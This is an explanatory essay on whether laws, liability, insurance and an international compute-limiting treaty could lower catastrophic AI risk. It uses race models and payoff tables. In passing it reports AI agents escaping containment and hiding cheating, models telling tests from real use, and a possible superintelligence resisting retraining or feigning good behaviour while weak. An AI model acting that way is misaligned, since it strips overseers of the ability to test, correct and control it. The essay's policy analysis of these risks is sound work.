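# Whether governance can reduce catastrophic AI risk, and how views on governance relate to risk estimates

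## What governance and catastrophic risk mean here

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, treaties, regulators and formal company commitments that constrain how people build or use artificial intelligence. Each of these is a governance institution. Many address familiar harms such as fraud or discrimination, while others address the possibility that advanced AI will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether governance institutions can make such harm less likely.

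Whether governance lowers catastrophic AI risk is a separate question from what we can infer about someone's view of governance from their risk estimate, though people often confuse the two. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that respondents who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may want a rule without thinking it would work. A low estimate is ambiguous too. A forecaster may give a low number precisely because she expects governments to step in, and would raise it if they stopped trying.

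### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, but the threshold varies by study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set it at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. This was a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and may revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It drew on AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments).

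With roughly eight billion people alive, 10% means more than 800 million deaths, about 800 times the lower figure. Covid-19, with about seven million officially recorded deaths, would easily meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would also meet the lower threshold. One person can therefore consistently give a 15% chance to an event that meets the lower threshold and a 1% chance to one that meets the higher. For the same reason, if one study gives 15% and another gives 1%, but they use different thresholds, a reader cannot conclude that the first panel was more worried. Estimates also depend on the time horizon, so a probability for the next five years can't be compared directly with one for the century.

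An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The death of a tenth of humanity would qualify only if it led to one of these. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines existential risk more broadly, as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This definition includes outcomes in which nobody dies early. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

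*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have permanently lost any real influence over civilization's direction. Whether disempowerment counts as "existential" is partly a value judgment, and forecasters who include it will tend to give higher risk estimates than those who don't.

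The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or something close to it, leaves most of these choices unstated. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that people use it for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the chance over a century or two, and the chance given that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Taboo P(doom)* adds that the term can mean either that a bad outcome is inevitable, in which case no institution could help, or that it will happen, in which case the number may already include a guess that institutions will fail. One reader, commenting under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that the figure is not conditioned on anything people do about the risk, though it might be far lower under effective global regulation than if everyone did nothing.

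### The threats and the institutions

Three threats dominate the discussion. The first is misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to make weapons, such as biological ones, or to carry out cyberattacks. The second is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The third is extreme concentration of power. In the most extreme case described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI lets one country, one company or even one person hold almost all global power.

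These threats differ in ways that matter for writing rules. Rules against misuse are aimed at people who intend harm, but loss of control could begin with a well-meaning developer. Definitions of loss of control also vary. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Losing control of a single model could meet that definition even if the world could still recover. Concentration of power may involve AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse to take part. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a small group with highly advanced AI might do without them.

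The evidence is uneven too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible on present evidence, though it treats further research on them as part of the foundation of AI governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists behaviour that undermines human control as both a major practical problem in current safety testing and an early warning. The two findings are compatible because a model that games its tests has shown one step toward a catastrophe, and the remaining steps need separate evidence.

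The institutions come in several kinds:

- A law imposes duties and penalties, usually with a regulator to enforce them.
- A technical standard spells out what a duty requires, for example which tests a developer must run and how.
- Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason for care without prescribing the precautions.
- A treaty binds states to one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, has drafted one; MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the proposal in brief.
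- A company framework is a developer's own published plan for managing risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most such plans remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues 2,206 proposed measures from 47 documents. The initiative cautions that the catalogue does not show which measures anyone uses or how well they work.

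### How an institution could lower the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way to picture the problem. Let C_AI(t) stand for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap between the two is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Neither quantity has a unit of measurement, so the equation is shorthand and cannot be used to calculate a probability. It does help classify what governance might do.

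Delay affects the first term. If a rule postpones a dangerous system, safety research and institutions have more time to catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. Delay does little good if nobody uses the extra time, or if a developer not covered by the rule keeps working on such a system.

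Required safeguards act on the second term. These include limits on what a system may access, filters against dangerous requests, and tests that a model must pass before release. None is fully reliable, since users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so safeguards are usually layered. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. If the same trick defeats all three, closer to one in ten gets through. The benefit of layering therefore depends heavily on the safeguards failing for different reasons.

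Rules can also expose hidden dangers by requiring disclosure, outside testing or incident reports. This matters most for systems that companies run internally before the public knows they exist. The weak point of this approach is the quality of the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected.

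Easing competition changes developers' incentives. A developer who slows down to make a system safer bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone benefits, including rivals. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem. A rule that binds all competitors removes the disadvantage of being cautious. A national law does this only among the firms it covers, which is one reason some proposals are international.

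Finally, an institution can limit the damage after prevention fails. The *Singapore Consensus* made societal resilience a separate pillar of safety research in 2026 because rising numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Hardened power grids and faster emergency response would help whatever the cause of an attack, including one that used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no one can recall. Resilience would help much less against a permanent seizure of power.

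Sienicki and Sienicki stress that blocking a necessary step in one pathway to catastrophe reduces the risk from that pathway, but that one must check the other pathways before claiming that overall risk has fallen. For example, confining the most capable models to a few licensed firms might make misuse harder but also make it easier to concentrate power.

### Wanting a rule, trusting it and expecting it

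"She believes in AI regulation" can mean three things. Policy support is the opinion that a rule should be adopted. Policy efficacy is the opinion that the rule would lower the risk if adopted. Policy expectation is the opinion that governments will adopt and enforce it.

Someone might think that an enforced treaty would halve the risk, but that it would set back medical progress too much and that no great power would sign it. She holds the efficacy opinion without the other two. Her position is plausible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the choice from the standpoint of people now alive and assumes that safety improves with time, so waiting reduces the danger. He still finds that moving quickly is best for many settings of the model, because those people will otherwise die of other causes. A campaigner who backs a weak bill as a gesture, doubting that it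 will pass or do much if it does, holds only the opinion that it should be supported.

Polls show that many people hold some of these opinions but not others. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that both the American public and AI experts worried more about too little government regulation than too much. Yet Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 67% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. That question does not separate two of the opinions, since a respondent may doubt that Congress will act or doubt that its rules would work. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, which suggests that the answers depend partly on who governs.

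The opinions do influence one another. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a meta-analysis covering fields such as health, the environment and gun crime, found that evidence that a policy works raises public support for it. Evidence that a policy fails lowered support in the main analysis, but that effect disappeared when the researchers excluded studies at high risk of bias, which left only three. People may still want a policy after they stop believing it works.

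### Risk reduction, and why nobody can observe it

The risk reduction from a policy is the probability of catastrophe without it minus the probability with it, all else equal:

risk reduction = P(catastrophe without the policy) − P(catastrophe with the policy).

If a licensing law would lower the risk from 10% to 7%, the reduction is three percentage points. If the law would raise the risk, the reduction is negative. Both probabilities must use the same threshold and the same period. "All else equal" means that the reduction is a causal effect, the difference the policy itself makes when everything else stays the same.

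For ordinary dangers, researchers can estimate such a difference by counting, for example by comparing crashes on many roads with and without a speed limit. They can't do this for a global catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count and only one world, which either has the policy or lacks it. Bostrom argues more generally that humanity has no track record of surviving new technological threats. An extinction would also leave nobody to record the result.

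The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that governance worked. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the licensing law works as described and that it does nothing. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 93% if the law works and 90% if it does nothing, so if no catastrophe follows, her confidence in the law should rise from 50% to about 51%. The estimates may also be wrong by more than the difference between them. Bostrom observes that when a disaster is estimated to be very unlikely, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis can easily be larger than the estimated chance of the disaster.

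Researchers therefore study things short of catastrophe, such as whether companies comply or whether a safeguard withstands attack, and they ask people for forecasts. They often use conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome assuming that some other event happens, such as governments signing a treaty. The difference between the forecasts with and without a signed treaty can differ from the treaty's effect, and people may even forecast a higher risk if governments sign when the treaty itself would lower it.

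Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very dangerous or fairly mild. A treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12% in the dangerous case and from 2% to 1% in the mild one. On average, it would cut the risk from 11% to 6.5%. But suppose also that governments sign mainly after a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe, and that warning shots are more common when AI is dangerous. If governments sign 80% of the time in the dangerous case and 10% in the mild one, the risk is about 10.8% given a treaty and about 5.3% given no treaty. The risk is about twice as high given a treaty, even though the treaty lowers it in both cases, because a signed treaty is evidence that AI is dangerous.

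Greaves makes the same distinction between evidence and cause when defining existential catastrophe. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent. If the public later discovers this, the discovery is terrible news about the future but does not make the future any worse.

Comparisons of people's opinions can mislead in a similar way. Two opinions may go together because another belief, their common cause, shapes both, even though neither opinion produced the other. For example, someone convinced that AI will soon outpace human control may for that reason both give a high p(doom) and favour strict rules. The match between the two answers would then not be evidence that the estimate led to the policy view, let alone that the rules would work.

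## The view that binding rules and standards can lower the risk

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think that strict, compulsory regulation could make it much less likely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made this case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. The companies say they are stuck in a race, but Bengio argued that the race is "not a law of nature" because they chose it (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He wants governments to license frontier AI (the most capable systems) as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that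 a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, report every security incident and carry liability insurance.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue from precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they write that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The Elders, a group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, had already said in 2023 that the industry "cannot be left to self-regulate". The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, similarly called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

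### Who gains from speed and who pays for it

The main reason for distrusting self-regulation is that a developer that releases a system early keeps the extra sales and investment, but if the system causes a disaster, most of the victims will be people who own no part of the company. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost because it falls on people other than the one who decides to incur it, like the smoke from a factory.

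Suppose that skipping six months of tests would earn a company $5 billion and add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice what the company gains. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. Skipping the tests is a good bet for its shareholders, even if its managers know the odds and mean no harm. The rewards for speed may also be far larger than in this example. Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) describes a "gold rush" that could be worth quadrillions of dollars.

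Developers would also die in an extinction, so some of the harm would fall on them, but they are a few thousand people among eight billion. The argument is more seriously limited because it gives the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who puts the added chance of disaster at 1 in 100 million will calculate an expected harm of $1 million and think the tests are a waste of money.

### The race model

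Competition makes the problem worse, because a cautious developer may lose to a less cautious one. The formal version of this argument comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

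A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

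s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, both choose complete safety.

Nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that neither team gains when both cut corners equally. If both lower their safety to 0.5, each wins half the time, the same as if both had been completely safe. A rule that forced both up to 1 would remove the danger without changing either team's chance of winning.

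So a developer can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. The Malta Independent's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the United Nations in September 2026 to regulate their technology. These requests fit the race model well, but a company might also make them because it hoped for rules its rivals would find harder to meet. Baird (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, that such warnings should end the debate over whether government needs to act, even though industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation.

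### A game with two developers

A smaller game makes it possible to say how strong a rule must be. Developers A and B each choose to be careful or hasty. If they choose alike, they split the market and earn 5 each. If only one is hasty, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 2. Each hasty developer also creates dangers, such as accidents that turn customers against the whole industry, which cost both developers 0.5 in expected losses. After subtracting those losses, the payoffs are:

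| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 5, B 5 | A 1.5, B 7.5 |
| **A is hasty** | A 7.5, B 1.5 | A 4, B 4 |

Haste raises A's payoff by 2.5 whatever B does, from 5 to 7.5 if B is careful and from 1.5 to 4 if B is hasty. The same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and get 4 each, though each would get 5 if both were careful. The table doesn't include the public's losses, which are additional.

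A promise does not change these numbers. Even if A fully trusted B to be careful, A would gain 2.5 by breaking its own promise. This is the theoretical case for binding rules over pledges, and it matches a complaint about President Trump's AI accord with the companies. Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define their own oversight.

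A fine works only if

fine × chance of detection > 2.5.

If the regulator catches one hasty developer in four, the fine must exceed 10 to deter haste, which is more than the 8 a developer can earn by hurrying alone. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 25. Developers will treat a smaller fine as a cost of doing business. If the fine is large enough, both developers are careful, each earns 5, and neither pays a fine.

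### What each kind of rule changes

Audits raise the chance of detection. If the fine is 10 and an audit catches 20% of hasty developers, the expected penalty is 2, which is too low to deter haste. If it catches 30%, the expected penalty is 3, which is high enough. The effectiveness of audits also depends heavily on who hires the auditor. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues that auditors have a conflict of interest when developers choose them, and he would rather require developers to buy liability insurance.

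Whistleblower protection also raises the chance of detection where auditors see least. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of catching haste and employees, independently, have a 20% chance of reporting it. Together they catch 36%, which brings the expected penalty to 3.6. Without protection, few employees may report haste, because they would risk their careers for everyone else's benefit, and those who do may have to resign first. Global Issues reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That warning alerts the public, but it is too general for a regulator to punish anyone. A regulator could act if a protected employee reported a specific breach, such as a skipped test.

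Disclosure duties can lower or raise the risk, depending on what is disclosed. In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed an open letter asking for public disclosure of AI breaches, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Publishing breaches helps regulators, customers and insurers to penalise haste. Merely telling A that B is careful achieves nothing in the game above, because A gains from haste whatever B does. Information about capabilities can even do harm. In the race model with two teams and μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

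Whether rivals should also learn about each other's capabilities depends on their enmity and on how important capability is (μ). If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, making every team's capability public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If both are 0.5, doing so lowers it from 78% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly suggest more sharing where both are low and more secrecy where either is high. A sensible rule for bitter rivals would therefore make incidents and precautions public but have details of capabilities sent to the regulator in confidence.

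Liability works best against harms that a company could pay for without going bankrupt. Suppose haste earns a developer 2.5 but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public 10,000. The expected harm is 10, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would lose 7.5 by hurrying. But if the developer owns only 1,000, bankruptcy limits its expected payment to 1, and it still gains 1.5 by hurrying. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because no courts would remain.

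Compulsory insurance is meant to close that gap. If the developer must insure against the full 10,000, an insurer that can recognise haste will charge a hasty developer 10 more than a careful one, and the developer pays before any disaster occurs. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge both the same. The developer then gains the full 2.5 from haste again, more than it would without insurance, because the insurer now covers the damage.

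The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of checking that insurers needed to curb risk as well as price it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A LawAI blog post by an employee of a start-up that insures AI leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their clients from liability.

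Insurers may also refuse to sell enough cover. EconoFact, an economics publication, notes that they lack reliable data on large AI losses. It cites a report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover in 2025 as its possible lawsuits might require. One alternative is a catastrophe bond, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds on which a developer would pay more interest if it scored badly on an independent safety index. Such bonds would bring in more capital, but someone would still have to measure safety correctly.

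### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In an August 2026 proposal, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that the US government should make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it has done for years with terrorist attacks. The estimates are meant to supply some of the missing data. The terrorism scheme grew out of a 2002 law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, under which the government shares the largest losses with private insurers.

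Each year the Treasury's insurance office publishes a scenario for insurers to model. In the one for 2026, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the claims for property damage, lost business and injured workers, then calculate how much they would pay and how much the government would. Estimated losses in a scenario with attacks on nuclear plants were more than $240 billion. All but small insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and the response rate is at least 90%. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in 2017. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

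Carpenter and colleagues accept as fair the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global, with one disaster setting off others, while the terrorism scenarios are narrow. They reply that a pandemic or a massive cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI was involved. They add that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a healthy market for terrorism insurance exists now. Some people fear that putting figures on scenarios would spread alarm, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that it would play down the least plausible ones.

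The proposal looks well worth its price, but an insurer needs both the size and the probability of a loss to set a premium, and the exercise would estimate only the size. It would not by itself show whether a particular developer was careful. The evidence of success that Carpenter and colleagues cite also concerns the health of the terrorism insurance market, not the number of attacks. The method suits a $240 billion disaster much better than an existential catastrophe, after which there might be nobody left to pay a claim.

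### Developers beyond the law's reach

Now suppose the law covers only A, which faces an expected fine of 3 for being hasty, while B works in a country where the law doesn't apply. B is hasty, so A earns 1.5 if it is careful and 1 if it is hasty. A therefore stays careful, and the law reduces the number of hasty developers from two to one. But A's payoff falls from 4 to 1.5, while B's rises from 4 to 7.5. A law covering both would have raised A's payoff to 5. With only A covered, A has a strong reason to lobby for repeal or move abroad, and its government, seeing a foreign company win, has a reason to let A hurry again.

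Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a rule that binds only one team, but their model can be extended to it. If a rule forces one team to be completely safe in the two-team case with a 50% chance of disaster, the other team feels less pressure. Because it fears a disaster too, it raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. It wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

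The result changes if the team not bound by the rule takes no precautions, regardless of what the other team does. It then always beats a completely safe team, and disaster is certain. Without the rule, the other team would cut its own safety to a third and win about 22% of races, and the chance of disaster would be 93%, so the rule makes things slightly worse. The value of a national law therefore depends partly on whether developers outside it fear what they are building.

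Supporters of binding rules mostly accept that national laws are not enough. Bengio told the Security Council that no member could contain the threat alone, and the 400 scientists want an international regulator. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports an interview in which he compared the guardrails he wants to nuclear arms controls, including treaties. The view that only treaties would be enough raises the question of whether states would keep them. Supporters can point out that a few governments acting together could cover most of the frontier, since by Bengio's account a small group in a handful of countries makes the important decisions. A government can also make foreign developers follow its rules if they want to sell to its citizens, but this gives it little control over systems that companies use only internally.

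### Whether a regulator could recognise the danger

The other difficulty would remain even if one law covered the whole world. A fine deters haste only if it falls on hasty developers more often than on careful ones. The condition is really

fine × (chance of fining a hasty developer − chance of fining a careful one) > 2.5.

A regulator that fines 30% of hasty developers and 20% of careful ones needs a fine above 25 to deter haste. If it can't tell the two apart, no fine will deter haste, because both groups are equally likely to be fined.

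This is a real worry for AI. Models can now often tell a test from real use, as the first section noted, so a dangerous system may pass its tests. After an AI summit in Seoul, Robinson wrote for The Elders that expertise in governments and international organisations was "struggling to keep up". The comparison with medicine and aviation is also weakest here. Aviation regulators know what to look for largely because they have investigated many crashes, but a global catastrophe might leave the world unable to learn from it.

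The usual reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Bengio's scheme, the developer must show that there is no flaw, so the regulator doesn't have to find one. If the experts remain unsure, the developer gets no licence. Bengio also wants those experts to be scientifically independent of the companies, and he wants a common definition of an AI incident so that reports from different developers can be compared. Baird would require independent reviewers to be embedded in the process, where they could presumably see more than an inspector who reads a finished report.

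This works well when too little is known about a particular system, but it doesn't help if nobody knows what would count as proof of safety. Bengio himself says that the companies offer no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admit. If he is right, an honest panel would have to refuse a licence to any system that could cause large-scale harm, which would halt development of such systems until the science improved. If the panel accepted weaker evidence so that development could continue, it would license some dangerous systems.

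## The view that only an enforced international halt would be enough

A licensing panel that refused every dangerous system would in practice halt the development of such systems, but only within its own territory. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares want governments to impose a halt openly and worldwide. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

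As Adler's review of the book explains, they worry that people may get only one attempt at building superintelligence safely. They don't think that doing so is impossible.

### Why the first failure may be final

When a toaster catches fire, engineers can find the fault and build a better one. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that this method doesn't work for a system that could kill everyone. Researchers can experiment safely only on weaker systems, and must then hope that the lessons apply to a much stronger one. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. In his view, a weak system with hostile aims has a reason to behave well because it would lose a fight.

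Plans to correct mistakes afterwards can fail too. In 1982, engineers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. A developer who plans to retrain a faulty superintelligence similarly assumes that the fault won't make it resist retraining.

If Yudkowsky is right, rules that permit building after tests leave most of the danger in place. How much danger remains depends on how well test results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Suppose a design has five fatal flaws. If tests on weaker systems find each one independently with 90% probability, the chance of finding all five is 59%. At 50%, it is 3%. One reader replied under Yudkowsky's essay that the real disagreement is about how much carries over, and that the essay can't settle this. The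 reply is fair, because Yudkowsky's examples show that careful engineers can fail at something new, but space probes also often succeed, and neither fact tells us how much would carry over for AI.

A Lawfare review of the book adds two open questions: whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

However, MIRI's case for a treaty does not require certainty that AI would cause extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters.

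### Why the halt would have to be global

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Closing one coal-fired power station, by contrast, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. On this view, if the researcher about to make the next advance suddenly died, someone else would make a different one a few months later, and if only Iceland allowed the work, a data centre there could still produce the system that kills everyone.

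Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't stop anyone else, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

### What the draft agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed, and a technical body would do the daily work. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the treaty would limit the amount of computing used, measured in FLOPs, or single steps of arithmetic.

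| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the maximum compute, and MIRI notes that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the maximum. People could still use existing models, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine.

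A limit on computing would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, then, a system that needs *C* FLOP today would need only

C / 3ᵗ.

A system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the maximum, would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. If these restrictions slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the same system would take about 11 years to fit. But one breakthrough could eliminate much of that delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

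### How inspectors would check compliance

Inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Running efficiently, those 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

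At each facility, inspectors could install cameras, measure the power supply and repeat some of the declared calculations to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one does. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

Checking compliance with the research ban would mean interviewing scientists, placing auditors in some organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. A small group trying an entirely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

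The scheme is also better at detecting forbidden training than forbidden uses of a finished model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. Models have become far more capable since then. If they can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to check what finished models are doing, and Scher and colleagues concede that this might become impossible.

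### What would happen to violators

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Council could order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, and could then call for sanctions or demand that the country give up chips. If a country still seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facility as a last resort. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had gone. Countries that never joined could face the same treatment. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first.

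Yudkowsky would apply this even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond by using them. He wants the threat of force to be explicit so that no government provokes an attack by mistake.

The draft is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council can order an inspection or a penalty only by consensus, so either country could veto action against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and on threatening to attack the violator's data centres. That threat is less believable against a great power than against a small state, so the violator might reasonably gamble that nobody would carry it out.

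### Separating the two premises

The case for a halt rests on the technical premise that developers can't make superintelligence safe in time and that tests won't reveal the danger. It also assumes, about institutions, that governments can stop everyone from building superintelligence and that no weaker measure would be enough.

Some invented figures show how much depends on each. Suppose that a superintelligence built without effective rules has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if safety is very hard and a 10% chance if it is easier. Licensing with tests lowers these risks to 80% and 3%. A halt that lasts until the science matures lowers either risk to 1%, but if the halt fails, a secret developer builds the system at the original risk. If *h* is the chance that the halt holds and *r* is the original risk, the risk under a halt is

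h × 1% + (1 − h) × r.

| | Licensing with tests | Halt with an 80% chance of holding | Halt with a 10% chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety is very hard** | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| **Safety is easier** | 3% | 2.8% | 9.1% |

If both premises are true, the halt is far better than licensing. Without the technical premise, the two policies are almost equally safe, and licensing is probably preferable because it gives up fewer benefits. A 10% chance of extinction is therefore a good reason for strong action, but not by itself a reason to prefer a halt.

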